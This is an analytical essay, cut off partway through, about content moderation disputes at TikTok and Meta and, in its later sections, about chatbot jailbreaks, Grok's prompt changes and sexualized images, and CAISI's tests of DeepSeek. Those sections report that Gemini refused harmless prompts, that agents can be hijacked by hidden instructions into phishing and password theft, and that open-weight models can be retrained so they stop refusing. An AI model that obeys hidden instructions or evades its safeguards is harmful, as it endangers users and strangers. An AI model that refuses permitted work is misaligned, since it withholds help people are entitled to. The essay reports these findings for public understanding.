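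Anyone with the app could check the error explanation by trying #cat. DFRLab's *Popular hashtag hidden from TikTok during anti-police protests in the United States* (2020) confirmed that people could still search for both protest hashtags, and several videos that used them had hundreds of thousands of views. The explanation held up, because a number on one screen was wrong but the videos kept reaching people.

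It did not cover everything that happened that night. DFRLab also found that searches for #acab, a slogan insulting the police, returned nothing on the evening of May 28, though the hashtag was back by the next morning. Searches for #fuckthepolice still failed on June 1. The mobile app still found #fuckthepaper, which suggests that a swear-word filter was not the cause. DFRLab could not establish why TikTok had hidden either slogan, and listed clumsy moderation, political targeting and fear of inciting violence as possibilities.

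Users had some reason to be suspicious, because old guidelines in which TikTok told moderators to suppress videos of "ugly" people had recently become public. In *A message to our Black community*, Pappas and Chikumbu (2020) apologized on TikTok's behalf to Black users who had felt suppressed, but maintained that the zero counts were "a display issue only".

### Instagram and Palestinian posts, 2021

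In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians and their supporters complained that Instagram and Facebook were removing or hiding their posts. The Oversight Board, a panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent inquiry, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy BSR. BSR interviewed staff and users, examined individual cases and had access to internal data. It found a mixture of faults, mistakes and deliberate policies.

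| What users noticed | What BSR found behind it | Fault or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that re-shared other posts failed on May 5 and 6 | Instagram glitches that affected people worldwide | Fault |
| Searches did not show #AlAqsa | A contractor's employee took the term from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Most people were using it for the Al-Aqsa Mosque. | Mistake, which nobody at Meta checked |
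| Wrongful removals of Arabic posts | Classifiers probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, and reviewers who may not have known the dialect | Mistakes that Meta's spending and staffing made likelier |
| Posts reached fewer people | Penalties from strikes, some of them mistaken, and an emergency measure that lowered all repeatedly re-shared posts | Both |
| Removal of praise for Hamas as a government | A policy on dangerous organizations with no exception for groups that govern | Choice |

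BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta also proactively detected far more suspected violations in Arabic, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Hebrew posts that broke the rules were more likely to stay up, and Meta had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis. Meta also wrongly removed some Israelis' content. On the busiest days, reviewers faced up to ten times the usual number of cases.

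BSR found no intentional bias, but it found unintentional bias, meaning policies and practices that looked neutral but affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but called Meta's censorship of Palestinians "constant and deliberate". The findings support much of their complaint but not the word "deliberate", at least if it means that someone wished to harm Palestinians. That distinction may not matter much to someone who lost an account at the height of a war.

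Outsiders could see that the hashtag had disappeared from search results, and users in other countries could confirm that their own stories had failed. But outsiders could not check the comparison between Arabic and Hebrew. Meta paid for the review and supplied the data, which BSR thought too unreliable to publish in detail.

Even BSR did not know what share of posts in each language actually broke the rules. Suppose people write 100,000 posts in each of two languages, and a platform removes 2,780 in the first and 1,445 in the second. If the first language had 2,000 violations and the second had 500, the platform could be treating both identically, catching 90% of violations and wrongly removing 1% of harmless posts. But if each had 500 violations and the platform still caught 90% of them, it wrongly removed about 2.3% of harmless posts in the first language and 1% in the second. Nobody can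 tell these cases apart by counting removals. BSR had evidence of wrongful removals, so its finding is stronger than a raw count would be, but it declined to say what the right rates were.

A perfect classifier for each language would have spared many Palestinians mistaken strikes on their accounts, but it would also have more thoroughly enforced Meta's ban on praising Hamas, including for how it governed Gaza. Meta attributed the ban partly to US law on support for terrorist organizations, and BSR noted that official terrorist lists focus disproportionately on Muslim groups. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, and said it was assessing another six. It declined the remaining one, to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should shape platforms' policies, because it preferred to rely on its own lawyers.

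### TikTok's new owners, 2026

On January 22, 2026, TikTok announced that a group of mostly American investors had taken control of its US business. The investors included Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump. Within days, users complained that videos about immigration raids and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis would not upload or got no views. Others found that they couldn't send the word "Epstein" in private messages.

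TikTok said a winter storm had cut power at an Oracle data center, disabling tens of thousands of servers and disrupting posting, recommendations and view counts (PetaPixel, *After a Disastrous First Week, TikTok US Says its Service is Restored*, 2026). Brown (2026), a journalist at the magazine Reason, quotes the company's notice that zero views were "a display error caused by server timeouts". She was inclined to believe this, partly because nonpolitical videos were affected too.

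In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics tested for political censorship by tracking public posts that contained certain keywords. Posts mentioning "ice", "trump" and "epstein" fell to almost zero on January 25, as did posts mentioning "recipe" and "oscar". Posts about the Minneapolis shootings and immigration enforcement recovered about a day later. A political filter would not have affected posts about recipes, so the findings support the outage explanation for the sudden collapse in posts and views. The researchers could not rule out that TikTok had suppressed a small number of posts, or only those critical of Trump, and they had no access to private messages.

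The "Epstein" messages are harder to explain. TikTok said it had no rule against the name, yet the app warned senders that their messages might violate its guidelines. NPR's tests found that some users could send the word and others couldn't, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026). The most useful test, by The Verge, found that the app also blocked harmless one-word messages such as "test" but allowed full sentences containing the same words, according to The Daily Dot's *Gavin Newsom vows to investigate TikTok censoring Trump-critical posts*. This makes a ban on the name unlikely, but doesn't identify what went wrong. In 2020 TikTok explained its bug in some detail, but this time it published only short statements. Future Social's *TikTok isn't censoring anyone* complained about this while defending the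 company.

The Daily Dot reported that some political videos on TikTok also showed the label "ineligible for recommendation" in place of a view count. It isn't obvious how a power cut would produce that label. But a few labeled videos prove little, because nobody outside TikTok knows how often the company labels other videos.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of TikTok's moderation after his office tried and failed to send the word "Epstein" on the app. The state does not appear to have published a finding. Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok's Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* argued that the First Amendment protects a platform's moderation choices from the state. If that is right, proof that TikTok's new owners were suppressing criticism of Trump would have caused a scandal but would not have shown that they broke California law.

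In a later study, *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) looked for lasting suppression. They checked 67 political accounts every hour from April 3 to 28 and compared views per follower on opposite sides of three topics. When they treated every hourly reading as a separate observation, they calculated that the odds of so large a gap between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos arising by chance were less than one in 10<sup>146</sup>. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead of hourly readings.

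The first method fails because a video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as its count at two. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which repeated readings overstate the amount of evidence:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of readings per video, about 184 on average, and ρ is the correlation between readings of the same video, which was 0.98. The design effect is therefore about 180, so the 173,050 readings carried only about as much information as 960 independent ones. As a check, Ibrahim and Girmay assigned accounts to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist. The hourly method still produced a significant gap 95% of the time.

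The study's corrected result rules out only large effects. The study could have missed suppression that left accounts on the favored side ahead in fewer than about 75% of pairings with accounts on the other side. It also had only 11 usable accounts on immigration enforcement, too few to support any conclusion about a subject that drew many of the January complaints, and it began more than two months after the outage.

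Audits can detect political skew. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes a 2024 experiment in which automated accounts watched partisan videos. TikTok showed Democratic accounts anti-Democratic material 14.2% of the time, and Republican accounts anti-Republican material 5.8% of the time. The experiment took place before TikTok changed ownership, so a similar skew in 2026 would not by itself implicate the new owners. The results also don't show that anyone at TikTok intended the skew.

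### Meta's "fewer mistakes", 2025

Meta's announcement of January 7, 2025, described a policy change partly as a correction of errors. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Mark Zuckerberg (2025) said it was time to return to the company's roots in free expression, and complained that governments and established media had pushed for ever more censorship. Allowing more speech and making fewer mistakes are separate changes, and a company can do either without the other.

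Moderation mistakes can be measured. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been wrong, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It then switched off some error-prone systems, raised the thresholds of others, required more than one review before certain removals, and relied more on users' reports for less serious violations. By its own count, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

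Meta also reported some of the drawbacks. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people saw to about 0.09%, which is still a small share but an increase of roughly 30% to 50%. The company attributed the rise partly to its work on reducing mistakes. Bullying also rose slightly.

A platform can halve its moderation mistakes without improving its judgment if it acts on less content. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down 54% from 7.4 million a year earlier. If the same proportion of those actions had been wrong in both periods, mistakes in this category would also have fallen by 54%, with no gain in accuracy. Meta's other changes probably improved accuracy somewhat, but a count of mistakes doesn't measure that improvement.

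Meta separately changed what it permitted. It deleted bans on calling women household objects and on calling transgender people "it", and expressly allowed users to argue that women should not hold certain military, police and teaching jobs (Sharma, 2025, *Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards place marginalised groups*). Users could now call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the old and new texts and found that Meta had also removed every mention of the offline violence that hate speech might cause. A moderator who removed a post calling gay people mentally ill on January 6 was enforcing the rules, but would have been making a mistake by removing it a day later.

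Changing the rules also changes the statistics, because Meta counts only content that breaks its current rules. If Meta allows an insult it used to ban, the measured amount of hateful conduct falls even if just as many people see the insult. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, made this objection to Meta's claim that harmful content had stayed roughly level. The objection is sound for hate speech, where the rules changed, and weaker for categories such as graphic violence, where Meta reported an increase.

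Meta published the wording of its new rules, and Zuckerberg openly defended the change as a matter of free expression. Whether Facebook should allow such speech is a political question, and he was entitled to take a side. But Meta also talked about reducing mistakes, which made the whole package easier to defend because nobody is in favor of mistakes. EFF had criticized wrongful removals for years and welcomed the promise of fewer errors in principle, but it doubted that the reform was sincere.

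### Which data would distinguish errors from policy?

To compare error rates between groups, researchers would need a random sample of posts, including those the platform removed. Independent reviewers who didn't know what the platform had done could judge each post against the written rules. Researchers could then calculate the error rates that BSR lacked, showing how often the platform removed harmless posts and how often it missed violations for each language or political side.

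Showing that a platform demoted a post requires ranking logs, which record how often the system offered the post to people and any penalty it applied. A video may get few views because TikTok rarely showed it or because people scrolled past it, and Ibrahim and Girmay note that only the platform's logs can separate the two. The best evidence comes from experiments inside the platform. In one that they discuss, Huszár and colleagues (2022) studied Twitter users whom the company had randomly excluded from its ranking algorithm. They compared this group with everyone else and found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries.

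Even that result doesn't show why the algorithm did so. To establish intent, investigators need a record of who changed a rule, threshold or blocklist, and when. BSR could explain the missing #AlAqsa hashtag because it had access to Meta's staff and records. Public data would not have revealed the role of a contractor and a Treasury list.

Outsiders have always had poor access to most data on content moderation, and in some ways their access has become worse. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers used to follow public posts, and replaced it with a library that most journalists can't use. TikTok offers a research interface, but researchers have found large discrepancies between its data and the numbers in the app. When TikTok denied having changed its algorithm in 2026, Benjamin Guinaudeau, an academic, said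 "we can't verify it", in Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). Federal cuts to misinformation research have also left fewer Americans to use the remaining data.

The European Union has moved the other way. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers can also request internal data. That same month, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made even public data too hard to obtain. The right to internal data covers only research into risks within the EU. An approved researcher could use it to study how TikTok ranks political videos in Germany, but the dispute over TikTok's new American owners was about what the app showed people in the United States.

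## From phone jailbreaks to chatbot safeguards, 2007 to 2026

When Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, it let the phone run only software that Apple had approved. Owners soon found ways to remove the restriction. They could do this because the software was on their own phones, whereas the software that enforces a social network's rules runs on the company's computers, where users can't change it. Owners called the practice jailbreaking, which EFF explained in 2009 as freeing a phone from Apple's software "jail". Estimates at the time put the number of jailbroken iPhones in the hundreds of thousands, and by July 2010 it was reportedly more than a million. Fortune's *No one ever went to jail for jailbreaking* (2010) describes three years in which Apple tried to stop jailbreaking and hackers jailbroke each new version of its software.

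### Apple's thirteen harms

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as an iPhone's operating system. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. EFF asked for an exemption for jailbreaking, and Apple opposed it.

In its first set of comments, Apple complained that EFF was really attacking "Apple's particular business choices", such as selling programs only through its own store. But it also relied heavily on security arguments. In a passage that LWN's *Apple* (2009) quotes, Apple warned that an exemption would destroy the "chain of trust" protecting users from malfunctions.

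In its answers to questions from the Copyright Office, Apple (2009) proposed "hacking" as a more accurate word than "jailbreaking". It said that fewer than 1% of iPhones were jailbroken, but that these phones caused the most commonly reported crash and had generated millions of crash reports. It also warned that jailbreaking made it easier to tamper with the part of the phone that connects to the cellular network. A hacker might then, it said, crash a cell tower or make anonymous calls, which would appeal to drug dealers.

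Apple could check the claim about crashes against its own records, and the crashes were a burden on the company. The claim about cell towers was much more speculative, because Apple described what a hacker could do but gave no example of anyone having done it.

Apple ended with a list of 13 harms. It included viruses and invasion of privacy, but also damage to the Apple brand, strained relations with developers, and "exposing children to age-inappropriate content". The last is a matter of content policy, since Apple would have objected to a jailbroken phone displaying an adult program even if the phone worked perfectly well. Apple insisted that all 13 were copyright harms and that nobody could separate them in a principled way.

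### The 2010 exemption

In the Copyright Office's 2010 rule, the Register of Copyrights found that a typical jailbreak changed fewer than 50 bytes of a program of more than 8 million bytes, and that owners did it for private use on phones they had bought. She concluded that changing the software to run independent programs was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. She wrote that Apple's objections came from its interests as the maker and distributor of a device and had nothing to do with its interests as a copyright owner.

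The Register did not find that Apple's security warnings were false. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, opposed this one, partly because it thought regulators and Congress should weigh the policy arguments. The Register replied that her only question was whether this one law stood in the way of lawful uses, and that other agencies remained free to restrict jailbreaking on other grounds.

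The exemption was narrow. It protected owners who jailbroke their phones but, as EFF pointed out, not the people who made jailbreaking tools, and it would lapse after three years unless somebody argued for it again. Apple could also keep repairing the flaws that jailbreaks relied on. A flaw that lets an owner change a phone's software may also let a criminal change it, so the same repair could protect both customers and Apple's control of the store.

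### The 2024 refusal for AI research

Jonathan Weiss later asked for a similar exemption for people who bypass restrictions on generative AI to study its biases. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security researchers, supported a broader version that covered "trustworthiness" research in general. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) argued that such researchers lacked the legal protection security researchers already had, and that this was likely to discourage them. This time NTIA was in favor.

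The Register recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed in October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the research did not appear to break the law, so an exemption would achieve nothing. The law protects measures that work like a lock, which opens when somebody enters a password or completes some other required step. A chatbot's safeguards don't work that way, since they let through an almost unlimited variety of prompts in normal use. The system also appeared to process a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt. The Office therefore said that chatbot jailbreaks were "not analogous" to phone jailbreaks.

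It said the line between allowed and forbidden prompts was unclear because safeguards that rely on statistics will miss some of what they should block, and because whether content is undesirable is "inherently subjective".

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Office's reasoning that common research methods do not by themselves violate this part of copyright law. But the refusal left researchers at risk of losing their accounts, which was probably the bigger problem. Midjourney, an image generator, had repeatedly banned an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. Another team cut back its tests of a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu because it risked losing its account. The Office found that these obstacles came from the companies' control of their own services, and no copyright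 exemption could have removed them. The Register accepted that the research was important. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Register suggested Congress and other agencies might be better placed to help.

### When a bypass became a vulnerability

A phone jailbreak let the owner of a device decide what ran on it. People began talking about jailbreaking chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but the person jailbreaking a chatbot was usually a customer of somebody else's service. The restriction also changed, from a list of approved programs to a policy on what the model may say or help with.

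In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone do what the system's operator has forbidden. A chatbot jailbreak fits that definition because the company is the operator. A phone's owner could reasonably claim to be its operator, so jailbreaking the phone could look like a repair to the owner and an attack to Apple.

Companies have a better reason than habit to use security vocabulary for chatbot safeguards. Jailbreaking a phone mostly puts the user's own phone at risk, whereas getting a model to help with a biological weapon endangers strangers. But people also say "jailbreak" when somebody gets a chatbot to write an explicit story or an insulting poem. If a company reports that it has fixed a hundred jailbreaks, readers can't tell how many of them could have hurt anyone.

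The word "jailbreak" can hide who imposed the restriction being removed. The Washington Times (2025) reported a security firm's finding that the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed Communist Party restrictions and gave propaganda answers to sensitive questions. It also reported that DeepSeek was "vulnerable" to jailbreaking, which it defined as removing software restrictions. By that definition, a user in Beijing who got the chatbot to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre would also have jailbroken it, but few American readers would have wanted DeepSeek to fix that.

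Models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) return users to something like the phone owner's position. Anyone with enough hardware can run a copy and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't suspend their account. The developer keeps control of a model that runs only on its own servers, although a government may intervene, as the United States did in June 2026 when it cited a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

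### Gemini's historical images

Chatbots can also embarrass their makers without anyone bypassing a safeguard. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of racially diverse people, such as German soldiers of 1943. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as often downplaying or ignoring white people. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

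The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He said Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world and may not want a picture of football players to show only one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. He wrote that Google had intended neither result.

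SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) called this a "bug", a word Raghavan did not use. The term fits the soldiers, which were plainly inaccurate and which Google had no apparent reason to want, but not the decision to show a range of people, which Google made on purpose and Raghavan still defended. According to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias". He promised technical changes but also new product guidelines, which would not be needed to fix a purely technical fault.

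Suppose nine in ten nurses in a country are women, and a user there asks for ten pictures of a nurse. Google could show nine women and one man to match the country, five of each to avoid reinforcing a stereotype, or ten women because a woman is the most likely guess for each picture. A historian can identify wrong answers to a request for a German soldier of 1943, but not to this one. Someone would still have to choose among the three, even with a more accurate model.

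### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers posts on Musk's social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated posts, including ones about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had promoted. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. xAI said the change, which instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, violated its policies. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok around the clock.

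If that account is right, the software followed its instructions, and the failure was in who could give them. xAI did not name the person. It had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Publishing the prompts helped with this kind of problem, because outsiders could now see at least the instructions xAI chose to post.

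In July 2025, days after Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized on July 12 and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying model. The update had added old instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, and to match the tone of the posts it answered. xAI said this led Grok to echo extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too eager to please.

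There is no good evidence that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and the company removed the instructions. But somebody had written them, and xAI did want a chatbot that offends the politically correct, which is how it had advertised Grok. As with Gemini, a deliberate preference had unforeseen results, although the two preferences came from opposite political directions. Calling either episode a malfunction describes the result accurately but omits the preference that led to it.

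That same month, users noticed that the newest version of Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none, and then searched for what Musk or the company might have said. This gave Musk's views unusual weight, whether or not anyone had ordered it.

### Grok's sexualized images

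In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit any picture posted there. Users asked it to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it often did so publicly, in reply to the women's own posts. Some of the pictures were of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

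In early January, Grok's account on X posted that lapses in safeguards had led to the images of minors and that xAI was urgently fixing the lapses. The chatbot generated this statement itself, so it is weak evidence of what the company thought. On January 9, X limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. A spokesman for Britain's prime minister objected that this turned creating unlawful images into a premium service.

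Limiting the feature to paying users didn't fix it. X later argued that the restriction helped it hold abusers accountable, which is plausible, since a payment card makes a user easier to identify. But a company that regards all such images as a failure would block them for everyone. On January 14, X announced that it would do this for edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear where that was illegal. The same day, Musk wrote that with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films.

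By then xAI had in effect published a policy. It would allow nude pictures of invented adults, refuse sexualized edits of real people, and adjust some limits to local law. Regulators could test whether Grok followed the policy, and in February Reuters reporters found that it still sexualized photographs of people even when told the subjects had not consented. xAI had made the separate decision to offer the public a sexual image generator months earlier, when it gave its video generator a "spicy" mode.

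### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that cited Gemini's pictures as a problem. Without naming Google, it described a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. The order required federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models are nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers in favor of dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

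The order defines DEI in AI to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent race or sex, and incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

These items call for different kinds of judgment. An agency can test whether a model draws the signers of the Constitution correctly, but to test whether it has manipulated racial representation in a picture of a nurse, the agency must first decide which mix of people counts as unmanipulated. A truthful answer about why loan refusals differ by race may have to report both studies that find discrimination and studies that find other causes. A model that used the phrase "systemic racism" to summarize the first group could satisfy the principle of truth-seeking and still arguably contain what the order calls DEI. The order thus settles some questions in advance as matters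 of accuracy, even though Americans disagree about both the facts and the values involved.

The order's defenders can reply that the government is only choosing what to buy. The order says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Gemini's errors had also shown that a developer's social aims can make a product less accurate, and an agency is entitled to refuse a tool that gets history wrong.

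The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 that was milder than the order's language. It required agencies to put the two principles into contracts for language models, and to obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. The guidance relied mostly on disclosure and set no passing score for neutrality. That was sensible, since there is no agreed way to calculate one, but vendors had to guess what would count as a violation. Under the order, a vendor that lost a contract for noncompliance could have to pay for removing its model.

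In August 2025, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups argued that Grok's record on race and antisemitism made it ineligible under the president's own order. In September, the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. The deal suggests that officials did not regard Grok's output on these subjects as the kind of bias the order was about, though it doesn't prove that they applied a rule unequally, because the guidance did not yet exist.

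### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On the day of the order, the administration also published an AI Action Plan. In it, the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI published its findings on DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

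| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best US model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results |
| Agent hijacking | Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | With a common technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, and US models to 8% |
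| Political narratives | DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as US models |

The hijacking result is a security finding in the ordinary sense. An agent is a model that carries out tasks, such as sorting email. An attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in the material it reads. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The user, the developer and the government all want an agent to ignore such instructions, so nobody's values are in dispute.

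The jailbreaking result is also meaningful, since a gap between 94% and 8% is far too large to blame on a few badly chosen questions. It matters most to a company that offers DeepSeek's model to the public and relies on the model's own refusals, and less to someone determined to misuse the model, who can download it and train the refusals away. Ticong (2025) reported the findings under the headline *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, which could describe both results, although one concerns attacks on the user and the other concerns requests by the user.

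The figures for hijacking and narratives are ratios, so they don't show how often either occurred. "Four times as many" could mean 4% of answers against 1%, or 80% against 20%. Relative figures can also be misread. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* said DeepSeek cost 35% more than the American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. The result was that the American model cost 35% less. If it costs 65 cents where DeepSeek costs a dollar, DeepSeek costs about 54% more.

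### Were the narratives a security flaw?

Independent evidence supports the finding that DeepSeek repeats official Chinese positions. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from SpeechMap.ai, a nonprofit project, showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled model yet. But such results depend heavily on how a tester asks. Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) describes a January 2025 experiment in which DeepSeek openly contradicted Beijing on several sensitive subjects, around the time NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found it repeating propaganda. Results can also vary by language, and CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

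CAISI was right to count a false statement about Xinjiang as an error. Calling it a security risk requires a further argument, for example that many Americans will rely on the model for news about China. That argument may be correct, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

The angriest criticism came from Eric Hartford, who develops models without the usual refusals and so has a stake in the subject. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation a "political hit piece". He stressed that CAISI had found no spyware or backdoor, which is true, but CAISI's release had not alleged either. He was wrong to say that it had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because the comparison included gpt-oss, which is open-weight. However, the release gives only a combined jailbreaking figure for the American models, so readers can't see how gpt-oss did by itself.

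His other objections are better. CAISI used some private benchmarks, which outsiders can't repeat. Keeping tests private is reasonable because developers could otherwise train models on the answers, but readers then have to trust the tester. He also pointed out that CAISI had looked for Chinese political bias but not American bias. As MeriTalk noted, CAISI also didn't test Grok, which had praised Hitler less than three months earlier. A comparison of political narratives that included Grok and asked about American subjects might have made the American models look less neutral, but it would not have changed how easily DeepSeek's agents could be hijacked.

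### From the findings to "dangerous and shortsighted"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a much broader conclusion, saying that DeepSeek's weakness "isn't just technical" and showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department had tested three models from one Chinese company. The results were a good reason not to let a DeepSeek agent handle email without extra protection, but they provided no evidence about French models, or even about other Chinese ones.

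CAISI's later work shows that a model's country of origin reveals little about how well its safeguards work. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that publicly available attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and that it refused most malicious cybersecurity requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak. However, GLM-5.2 resisted CAISI's own automated attacks less well than closed American models, answered more sensitive biology questions, and never refused requests to develop working attacks on software when they had no openly malicious purpose. CAISI tested the American models with the additional classifiers that their public versions use, while it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. This is a fair way to compare what users get, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the models themselves.

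The cost finding held for less than a year. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in 2026, the model was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, although it was about eight months behind the best American models in ability.

Lutnick's objection to foreign AI would apply even to a Chinese model that was cheap, accurate and impossible to hijack, because Beijing would still have power over the company that makes it. That is a serious argument against using a service that runs on Chinese servers, which Beijing could cut off or spy on. It is weaker against a model that an American company has downloaded, because the developer can't withdraw that copy or see what its users type.

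## Anthropic and the Pentagon: a contract dispute argued as a security risk, 2025 to 2026

Lutnick's objection to foreign AI was fundamentally about who has power over the supplier. In early 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025, made a related argument about an American company, Anthropic. It decided that relying on Anthropic's Claude gave the company too much power over military operations, and it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier from some or all defense work. The dispute had begun over two limits in a contract.

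### Two limits on paper

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 national security users had their own versions, Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

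Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting machines choose and kill targets without a human decision.

These two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The public version of Claude has automated safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores for prompts and could not change what the model did. Anthropic could not see the scores or the department's prompts, so it had no direct way of knowing whether the department was keeping to the terms.

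In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked for an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use an AI system for anything the law permits, even if the vendor's own policy prohibits it. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the clause added to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

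### Reliability, the law and the vendor's veto

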